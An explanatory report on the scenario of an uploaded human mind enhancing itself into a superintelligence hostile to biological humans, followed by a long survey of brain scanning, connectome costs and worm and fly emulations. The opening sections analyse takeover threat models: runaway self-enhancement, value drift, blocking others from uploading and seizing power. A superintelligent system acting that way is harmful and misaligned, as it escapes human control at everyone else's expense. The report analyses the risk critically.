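# Mind uploading and recursive self-enhancement as a route to a superintelligence hostile to biological humans

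## The scenario and the assumptions it makes

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer. Someone would scan a brain in very fine detail, build a working model from the scan and run the model on a computer. If this worked, the running program would have the person's memories, skills and desires. Nobody has come close to doing this with a human or mouse brain.

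One worry about mind uploading is that a single uploaded person could keep making herself more intelligent until nobody else could compete with her or stop her. Software is easier to alter than brain tissue, and each gain in intelligence could help her find further improvements. What happened to everyone else would then depend on what she wanted. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called this "take-over by a transcending upload" and gave it two paragraphs in a long list of ways humanity might lose its future.

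### What counts as an upload

Many things that people loosely call uploads would not qualify for Bostrom's purposes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in separating simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce what caused them in the original. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail.

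Their example is a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, the technology behind chatbots) trained on one person's diary. Such a model may copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would either retrieve the memory from a copy of the trace that held it in the brain or report that it found none. More training on the diary would not solve the problem, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

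The important trait for the takeover scenario is how a person would treat others if nobody could stop them. Few people record this in a diary, so a model of their writing can only extrapolate. An emulation would carry over whatever dispositions the brain actually had, including ones its owner never noticed.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings, and an upload is a whole brain emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories, skills and values. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, and the scenario requires the highest grade on each behavioural scale: complex behaviour, a complete personality profile, learning over years, and behaviour that still matches the original person's in unprecedented situations. A mind that keeps rebuilding itself would face such situations almost constantly. No model to date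 scores highly on all of Zanichelli and colleagues' scales.

Bostrom's account of successful uploading also includes consciousness. The 2025 survey leaves that question out, but this matters little for how a takeover would work, since an emulation that worked as the brain worked would make the same plans whether or not it felt anything. Consciousness does affect how bad the result would be. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined a society full of intricate and very clever structures with nobody in it whose welfare mattered, and a world left to a single unconscious upload would be an example.

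### Superintelligence and value drift

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, and he counted social skills and wisdom among these areas as well as creativity in science. He did not specify what the intellect runs on. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes a similar definition from his later book *Superintelligence* and notes that a human with enough technological augmentation could also qualify. An enhanced upload could therefore qualify, although most discussion of superintelligence concerns artificial systems with no human original.

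Companies and the scientific community do not count as superintelligences under Bostrom's definition. They accomplish things no individual could, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, he noted that you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion slightly complicates one version of the upload scenario. Ten thousand copies of a good engineer would do an enormous amount of engineering, but by the same test they might amount only to a very well coordinated firm. They could still be dangerous even if none of them was a superintelligence.

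Value drift here means a change in what a mind ultimately cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed. LessWrong's *value drift* entry defines the term more broadly, as any change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often an unintended one. This report needs the narrower definition to distinguish a man whose character changes after a blow to the head from a woman who gives up a prejudice after thinking hard about it, since her earlier self might well have approved of the process.

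### Bostrom's two paragraphs

The scenario assumes that uploads arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. Bostrom argued that there are three fairly direct ways to make an uploaded mind more intelligent: run it faster, give it more computing resources, or streamline its architecture. Past a certain point, the enhanced upload may be clever enough to work out further enhancements for itself. Each smarter version is then better at designing the next.

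What happens next depends on how fast the runaway is. If it is sudden, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays at a roughly human level. That advantage may well bring corresponding power, since the upload could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. It might also be able to prevent other people from uploading, if it were determined to. The future could then reflect the preferences of one egoistical individual, and Bostrom thought that in the worst case those preferences would produce something worse than worthless.

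The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had started from the same supposition but expected many uploads rather than a single dominant one. Uploads would copy themselves quickly and cheaply, wages would fall, total wealth would rise, and Darwinian selection would again strongly influence human values. Bostrom's scenario, in which one upload becomes a despot, depends on the enhancement being sudden. If the gains come slowly, other people upload as well and keep pace.

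Bostrom gave no probability for the upload scenario, but he said he had ordered the scenarios in each class roughly from most to least probable. The transcending upload comes first in its class, ahead of a superintelligent program with faulty goals. He thought the class as a whole had substantial probability, and that it would be misguided to set the chance of existential disaster of all kinds below 25 per cent. These were subjective judgements, and the ranking depends on the scenario's opening supposition, which has lost more plausibility since then than its other assumptions. Uploaded minds that turn on humanity are also a staple of science fiction, and Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", by which people overestimate the probability of dramatic futures that novels and films have made familiar.

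### Why a shriek and not extinction

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to severely and permanently limit what that life could become. He divides such outcomes into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses nearly everything we value. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable.

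The takeover is a shriek because the upload is posthuman and descends from Earth's intelligent life. By these definitions, an upload who killed every biological human and lived on would still not have caused a bang, so the label doesn't show whether ordinary people survive. The only hostile act Bostrom described is milder than killing. The upload denies others the chance to follow it, and they might live out normal lives and die. Hostility to biological humans could mean anything from that kind of exclusion to extermination, and an argument that exclusion is likely may not make extermination any more likely.

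Bostrom admitted that shrieks are hard to identify because one first has to know what is "desirable", but he thought this scenario would count as one on most reasonable interpretations. The word "egoistical" is important because he did not think rule by a single power was bad in itself; whether it was bad depended on whose values it served. He used the term singleton for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. In the 2004 paper he argued that a singleton might be the only protection against a different upload catastrophe, in which many uploads compete. Those who hand over parts of their minds to specialist modules, or who give up play and friendship for unbroken work, outcompete those who do not, and what people value disappears without anyone having seized power.

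### Three ways to end up with a hostile upload

The 2002 scenario does not require the upload's values to change. Successful uploading preserves them by definition, and enhancement then gives the upload more power to act on them. In a footnote, Bostrom granted that intelligence enhancements "can make evil persons better at pursuing their wicked ambitions", though he still thought such technologies worth promoting on balance. The claim that superhuman intelligence would corrupt a decent person is separate and needs its own evidence.

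The simplest source of harm is therefore the original person, because a perfect copy of someone selfish, cruel or fanatical would share those traits. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon counted it in favour of emulations that they share human values, then showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the downsides. Better scanning would not solve this problem, but choosing carefully whom to upload might help, if anyone can tell in advance how a person would behave when no one could restrain them.

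Copying errors are a different problem, because they could make the upload of a kind and sensible volunteer dangerous. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum criteria for calling a model an emulation, but they stress that a model can meet these without being an accurate copy. Their threshold for "whole brain" is only 90 per cent of the neurons. They also regard it as unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond. If some omitted detail of this kind matters more for sympathy or restraint than for reasoning, the upload might solve equations as well as the original did but care much less about other people, and a test of its mathematics would not reveal the fault.

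An upload's values can drift during enhancement even if the original person was decent and the copy was perfect. Salamon thought that uploads could in principle enhance their own minds by altering the emulated brain, but warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". This risk differs among Bostrom's three methods. Running a mind faster leaves its structure unchanged, but gives it more experience in each calendar year, and experience changes people. Streamlining the architecture alters the machinery that holds the person's values, and an upload without a complete theory of that machinery would have to guess at the side effects.

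### The links in the chain

For the catastrophe to happen, seven things have to go a particular way, in roughly this order.

1. Someone scans a particular human brain and obtains a record detailed enough to fix that person's memories, skills and values. A generic map of the human brain would not do.
2. Modellers turn the static record into a mind that runs. It must be able to learn, because a mind that cannot learn cannot do research on itself.
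3. Computers run the model at human speed or faster, at a price somebody will pay, and before anyone has built a more capable artificial intelligence. Otherwise the upload starts out behind.
4. Enhancement works, each gain helps to find the next, and the process goes fast enough that other uploads and organisations cannot catch up.
5. The mind that comes out of this places little or no weight on the interests of biological humans, whether because of the original person, a copying error or drift.
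6. Those values give it a reason to act against people. Indifference alone might lead it to leave them be.
7. It can get its way against opposition. Bostrom covered this step with little more than the remark about new technologies. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tied much of the danger to computer security: if computing time is easy to steal, they concluded, brain emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics.

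Each link the scenario requires makes it less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links other than the one about values has a 0.8 probability of holding if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The link about values is different because any one of three sources is enough to produce a hostile upload. If each source independently had a 0.1 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Proving that enhancement never disturbs anyone's values would remove only one source, lowering that chance to 0.19. By contrast, proving that enhancement never runs away would rule out the whole scenario in Bostrom's form.

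The links also affect one another, so multiplying separate guesses about each would be misleading. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it generally safer for brain emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. If they are right, hardware speed at the time of the first upload helps determine whether anyone can gain a large lead.

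## Scanning a human brain

The takeover scenario begins with a detailed scan of one person's brain. The usual plan is to make a connectome, a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Using dead specimens, researchers have finished connectomes for a few small animals. The largest covers the brain and nerve cord of a fruit fly, and a human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

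### From tissue to wiring diagram

The work begins with chemical fixation. Technicians pump a preservative such as an aldehyde through the blood vessels, which bonds the proteins together and locks the tissue in place. They have to be quick, because brain cells start to break down once blood stops flowing. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues asked 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival how long the wiring would last in a promptly cooled brain. Most thought the chance that 95 per cent of synapses could no longer be traced to their cells would reach 50 per cent between three hours and five days after cardiac arrest. Answers changed most steeply between 12 and 24 hours. These are enthusiasts' guesses, but even they thought the best results would come from starting before legal death, as laboratories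 do with animals.

For electron microscopy, a machine next cuts or shaves the fixed brain into layers typically about 30 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A human brain is roughly 167 millimetres long, so slicing it from front to back would give more than five million sections. In practice, technicians would first divide it into slabs. Slabs a millimetre thick work well at present, though bigger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

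The images have to be sharp enough to follow the thinnest parts of a neuron. A synapse is a few hundred nanometres across, but the gap within it is only 20 to 30 nanometres. The finest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. So researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres.

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometres apart. A single tracing mistake can split the axon in two or merge it with its neighbour in the reconstruction. Some human axons are far longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

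People correct these mistakes by proofreading, which is currently the slowest and most expensive stage. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people. Automation is improving fast. One recent system, PATHFINDER, raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. That gain would still leave nearly two million person-years of work, but no physical law prevents software from doing the rest.

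### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

Electron microscopy produced nearly all the existing maps. Heavy metals such as osmium stain the tissue, and an electron beam shows the cell membranes in more than enough detail. The images leave out most of the chemistry. Two synapses can look alike but contain different receptors, the proteins that determine how a neuron responds to a signal. The images also reveal little about which ion channels a neuron has, and these affect how readily it fires. Gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, are about two nanometres wide and are hard to detect.

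Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers embed a thin piece of tissue in a gel, loosen its proteins and add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but in tissue that has swollen 16-fold, that distance corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original brain. In mouse cortex, a method called LICONN reached a resolution of roughly 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, enough to trace neurons about as accurately as electron microscopy does.

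Researchers can also stain the same tissue with fluorescent antibodies that bind to chosen proteins. The LICONN team used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions. Another group stained more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. But a synapse contains many more kinds of protein, and the method reveals only the molecules that researchers chose to label. Each extra round of staining also takes more microscope time. Both techniques record only a single moment, so researchers need other experiments to learn the rules by which synapses change.

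Choosing the wrong labels would matter much more for a person than for a mouse, because the laboratory could scan another mouse. If an unrecorded receptor later turned out to shape how a person handles anger, the laboratory would have only one copy of that person.

A related technique might remove much of the proofreading. If every neuron made its own combination of marker proteins, software could match two fragments by their "barcode" even where the tissue between them was damaged. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, tried this with 18 proteins in mouse hippocampus and made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with a single colour. The neurons must make the markers while they are alive, so a human volunteer would need brain-wide gene therapy before dying. Viruses can deliver the genes, but a promising one given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of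 brain cells.

### The estimate for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how long it would take to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. At 10 nanometres per voxel, the brain comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and image up to about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. One such microscope would take about 80 years, and twenty would take about four years.

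Scanning 500 cubic millimetres of brain would take 80 microscope-years, where a microscope-year is one machine running without a break for a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times as much, so at the same rate it would take 192,000 microscope-years. Finishing within a decade would take about 19,000 machines, and only a handful of sites in the world now have several.

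An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If each lasted five years, the scan would use up 38,000 of them, for a total of $38 billion to $760 billion including maintenance. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that operating one costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would take the total above a trillion dollars.

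Expansion microscopy is worse at the speed LICONN achieved, but a faster microscope could cut the time for a human brain to about 16,000 microscope-years. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a human brain would need roughly 890,000 microscope-years. The team used a standard microscope that read only 17 million voxels a second, while ExA-SPIM, a faster design, reads 946 million, or 56 times as many.

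That figure is for a microscope nobody has built. ExA-SPIM achieved its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres, far too coarse to trace every neuron, so someone would have to combine its optics with LICONN's tissue preparation. Part of the apparent gain over electron microscopy also comes from deeper voxels. With 10-nanometre cubes, the same optics would need about 40,000 microscope-years. Still, the instruments are cheap, at $175,000 to $250,000 each, and 16,000 of them could finish in a year for $2.8 billion to $4 billion. That price excludes preparing more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue, the extra rounds of staining, and everything after imaging.

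At two bytes per voxel, images of a whole human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The world's total digital storage in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues' web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for a brain, which is what one byte per voxel would produce. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would bring 2.4 zettabytes down to about 19 exabytes, within reach of the largest data centres.

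The finished map would be far smaller than the images. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and 170 trillion is a common working figure. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so recording the neurons at both ends of a synapse, plus six bits for its strength, takes 80 bits, or ten bytes. A map of 170 trillion synapses would therefore take up 1.7 petabytes, about a millionth of the raw data. Molecular details would add to this, but copying the finished map would be easy compared with making it, and anyone who stole the file would have most of what the scan had cost billions to produce.

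The falling cost per neuron is the most encouraging trend. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, from sample preparation to proofreading. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the rate is probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. Proofreading just the nearby branches of one mouse pyramidal cell, a common but difficult type, takes around 40 hours and costs about $400 even with cheap labour. To map a human brain for $10 billion, the cost per neuron, which has fallen 165-fold in about forty years, would have to fall another 860-fold, to about 12 cents.

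### The connectomes that exist

The table shows what researchers have mapped at the level of individual synapses. The fly entries are current to September 2026. The others come from Zanichelli and colleagues' survey and are current to September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten brains and two whole animals, complete |
| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 in the brain | One female brain; one male brain with nerve cord, both proofread |
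| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged; proofreading under way |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, some 1,700 of them proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with about 16,000 cells, 104 of them proofread |

The human sample came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It was 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and scanning it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Teams working on the mouse brain now aim to scan ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of it.

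Flies are the best guide to what a complete brain map involves. FlyWire, an online collaboration led from Princeton, published a map of a female fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, then mapped a male's entire central nervous system. They ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. The machines shave the sample with an ion beam, which gives fine, even images but is slow. At that pace, imaging a human brain would take more than 100 million microscope-years. Proofreading the male fly's map took an estimated 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron.

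The final version of the male fly connectome, published in September 2026, contains 166,700 neurons sorted into 11,710 types. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it is the largest whole-brain connectome to date.

Even this map is incomplete. In their 2025 version, Berg and colleagues found that only 40.1 per cent of the synaptic connections had a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others lead at one end to a fragment that nobody has attached to a cell. The software also missed about a fifth of the synapses, and about a fifth of those it reported were false. These gaps and errors do little harm to fly research, because the same cell types recur from one fly to another. The team matched 97.5 per cent of the neurons to a type in earlier maps.

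An upload would tolerate much less error. People presumably share most of their cell types too, and whatever makes one person different from another lies in details that matching by cell type ignores. The fly results also suggest that small differences can have large effects. Just under 5 per cent of the male's brain neurons are absent in females or have a different form, and about 12 per cent are wired differently, yet the two sexes respond very differently to the same stimuli. The analogy is loose because evolution shaped those differences, while scanning errors would be more scattered. Still, a claim that a scan is "95 per cent accurate" is hard to interpret without knowing which 5 per cent is wrong.

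### Why the scan kills

Neither electron microscopy nor expansion microscopy can be used on a living brain. Electron microscopy requires cutting the tissue into very thin sections or stripping its surface away layer by layer, and expansion microscopy requires soaking the tissue in gel and swelling it to many times its size.

Light can enter living tissue, but cells scatter it, which limits how deep it can image. Three-photon microscopy, the deepest-reaching method, gets down to about 1.3 millimetres, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Its resolution, around half a micrometre, is also more than thirty times too coarse. Ultrasound goes deeper, but it currently images the brain at a resolution of about 100 micrometres. Higher frequencies could in theory improve that to 15 to 25 micrometres, which is fine enough to pick out single neurons but far too coarse for synapses. Tissue also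 absorbs those frequencies more strongly.

X-rays come closest, since they pass through thick tissue and researchers have used them to resolve individual synapses in specially prepared samples at very low temperature. But finer images require a higher radiation dose, which damages even tissue treated to withstand it. A consortium of Asia-Pacific laboratories plans to X-ray a whole human brain at 300-nanometre resolution, but it will use a dead brain cut into sections and does not aim to show synapses.

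A non-destructive scan may still be possible, but it would have to extract petabytes of detail from a living brain without overheating it, and no known method comes close to doing that.

If scanning destroys the brain, the first person to be uploaded would have to agree to die, or be dying already. That limits the pool of candidates and could skew it towards people with unusual convictions, which matters if the upload's later conduct depends on who the original was. Nobody could compare the behaviour of the upload with that of the living original.

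### Does the preserved structure hold a person's memories?

There is good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity, which stops at death. If they did, even a perfect map of the brain would be of little use. In some heart and aortic operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity ceases. *Structural brain preservation* collects evidence that these patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. Worms have also kept learned behaviours after being frozen and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes that result as a proof of principle, though nobody has independently replicated it and a worm has only 300 neurons.

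These cases show that something lasting in the tissue holds the memories, but not which features a scan has to capture. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, put that question to 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular details. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, molecules included, would in principle allow someone to recover even one specific memory, and 32.1 per cent disagreed.

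They also disagreed about how detailed the snapshot must be. Most thought that reading it would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. If they are right, a plain electron microscope map would not be enough, even if it showed all the wiring.

Survey respondents then considered a brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehydes and cold. Their median estimate of the chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41 per cent. Few gave answers near that figure, with most clustering around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among specialists in memory traces and 50 per cent among the other neuroscientists, but the difference was not statistically significant.

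Respondents gave a median estimate of 40 per cent for the chance that such a brain could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others replied, so the sample may not represent the field. The questions were about memory, so the survey does not provide an estimate for traits such as temper and sympathy, which may depend more on chemical signalling.

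The median respondent expected a worm to be emulated around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, was more optimistic, saying human emulation was "likely a few decades away".

The neuroscientists' median estimate of the chance of a successful emulation rose from 40 to 62 per cent if researchers could record the activity of the animal's own brain cells before preserving it. In people, a single high-density probe inserted during brain surgery currently records about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

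## Turning a wiring diagram into a working mind

To make a connectome run, modellers also need rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how experience changes its connections. Their rules for fast electrical signals are good, but their rules for learning, which an upload would depend on from its first day, are much less reliable. Forty years after the first worm connectome, nobody has a model that can do everything the worm does.

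### Modelling a neuron

Most neurons communicate by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the axon. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest descriptions of this, treats a neuron like a leaking bucket. Incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage drains back towards a resting level, and if it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used two equations of this kind for every neuron in a fly's brain:

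dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage (−52 millivolts), and g is the input still acting on it from other neurons. T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how fast the input fades. When another neuron fires, g changes abruptly 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from that neuron, rising if the sender is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. One spike arriving through about 160 excitatory synapses at once can just make a resting neuron fire. Weaker connections have to act together within a few hundredths of a second to do the same.

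Real neurons are more complicated than the simplest models of them. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, first developed for the squid's giant axon, represents the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, so it reproduces the shape of a spike as well as its timing. Multi-compartment models divide a neuron into segments, or compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, with current flowing between neighbours. A branch in these models can produce its own local spike or respond only when two signals arrive together. Some models have thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough for many purposes.

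Each extra channel or compartment adds numbers that someone has to measure or guess. The best measurements come from patch clamping, in which a researcher attaches a fine glass electrode to a single living cell. Modellers used to adjust their numbers by hand until the simulated voltage looked right. They now automate the search, either by repeatedly varying sets of values and keeping the best, or by gradient descent, the method that trains modern AI systems. But quite different sets of values can reproduce the same recordings, so two models that behave the same on every input tested in the laboratory may behave differently on a new one.

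Nobody could patch-clamp 86 billion neurons, so a human emulation would have to infer most of these values from the scan. There is some support for this idea in mouse cortex, where Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning many such relationships in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to larger brains.

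### Fast signals and slow changes

Synapses change on several timescales. Over a few seconds, a busy synapse may weaken as it uses up its supply of transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal, and then recover. Simple models of this fit the data well. Learning and long-term memory depend on changes that last hours, days or longer, and these are difficult to model.

The best-known rule for lasting changes in synaptic strength is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If one neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the neuron it feeds, the synapse between them strengthens, and if it fires just after, the synapse weakens. The basic rule doesn't capture what happens when neurons fire at different rates or in bursts, so modellers have added interactions among several spikes, or simulated the calcium that flows into the cell and triggers the change. Neither the basic rule nor these additions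 cover the growth and loss of synapses, or the chemical signals that affect what a brain learns from an experience.

Better rules for how synapses change are hard to get because researchers would have to follow the same synapses in a living brain for hours or days, which a destructive scan cannot do. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they receive artificial patterns of stimulation, so a rule learned from them might not hold in a living brain.

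Many modellers avoid the problem by leaving out long-term plasticity. A person emulated this way, with frozen synapses, might talk sensibly and recall her childhood, but she would not remember the conversation the next day. She could keep notes, as people with severe amnesia do, but practice would never make her better at anything. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two human models, and even the more detailed one has this limitation.

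Freezing an upload's synapses would make it a poor candidate for recursive self-enhancement, but would protect any values stored in them. An upload that can learn is more capable, but errors in its learning rules could change those values.

### How much detail is enough?

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels at which someone might try to emulate a brain.

| Level | What the model represents |
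|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules, as in a conventional AI program |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire spikes |
| 5 | Electrical compartments and ion channels within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
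| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes are within the cell |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

An informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap favoured levels 4 to 6. The level of detail needed is still an open question, and it may differ between thinking and learning. A level 4 model might reproduce a person's reactions over a few seconds, but if her learning depends on which genes a cell switches on after a stressful day, the model would need at least some of level 7. It would not have to simulate every molecule if a simpler rule gave the same result.

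Zanichelli and colleagues are more specific about what counts as a minimal brain emulation. They ask for:

- a complete connectome with verified synapses
- neurons from roughly the whole body
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells that are not neurons
- full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections
- neurons with several compartments
- several interacting systems of neuromodulation, with feedback
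- time steps of microseconds or less

No existing model comes close to meeting the whole list.

### Models of the worm

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, as it has only 300 neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, connected a model of its nervous system to a simulated body. The virtual worm could crawl, and the team compared its movements and neural activity with recordings from real worms. But signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated nervous system received no feedback about the worm's movements. The team also had patch-clamp data for only a few ion channels and used values from other species for many of the rest.

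BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, simulates a worm's brain and body interacting in a closed loop. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and drives a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Zhao and colleagues checked five neurons against patch-clamp recordings and compared the correlations between pairs of neurons' activity in the model with those in live worms. The mean squared error for the correlations was 0.076, which implies a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

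Zhao and colleagues tuned the model's synapses to reproduce this activity, so the match is partly a result of fitting. The crawling is better evidence, but it is only one behaviour. Real worms also learn to avoid smells they associate with harm, and BAAIWorm cannot learn.

Experiments on live worms suggest another reason for the slow progress. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry such signals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation accounts for them.

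### Models of the fly

Fly models have done surprisingly well with less biological detail. Shiu and colleagues took 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and used machine-made predictions of which were excitatory and which were inhibitory. They gave every neuron the same equations and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. Then they activated sensory neurons in the model and observed which other neurons fired.

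In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons fired a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. To test whether the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths. The motor neuron then fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas before it had fired in all of them. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed this.

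Overall, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions matched experiments. Of those predictions, 106 came from one test of whether activating a type of cell would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95 per cent, but most cell types had no effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent. Without that test, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with such simple neurons.

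No neuron in the model fires without input, so an inhibitory neuron switched on by itself has nothing to suppress, and the model misjudged some circuits that depend on inhibition. It also got a cell type called Usnea wrong, probably because that cell works through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues warned that the model would poorly represent circuits with a lot of neuromodulation. In people, such circuits influence mood and motivation.

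On 8 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, announced that it had given this brain model a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal". A video shows the virtual fly following taste cues towards some banana, stopping to groom when dust collects on it, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a program that connects a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two types of descending neuron control steering, another sets the forward speed, and others trigger grooming.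 Separate controllers, which researchers had already trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into movements of the body's 87 joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its senses update, and the cycle repeats.

The company was frank about the limits. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, but the team used only a few and chose by hand how they should affect the body. It also added a model of the visual system, but described its activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. Plasticity and hunger are largely missing, and Andregg's announcement acknowledged that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

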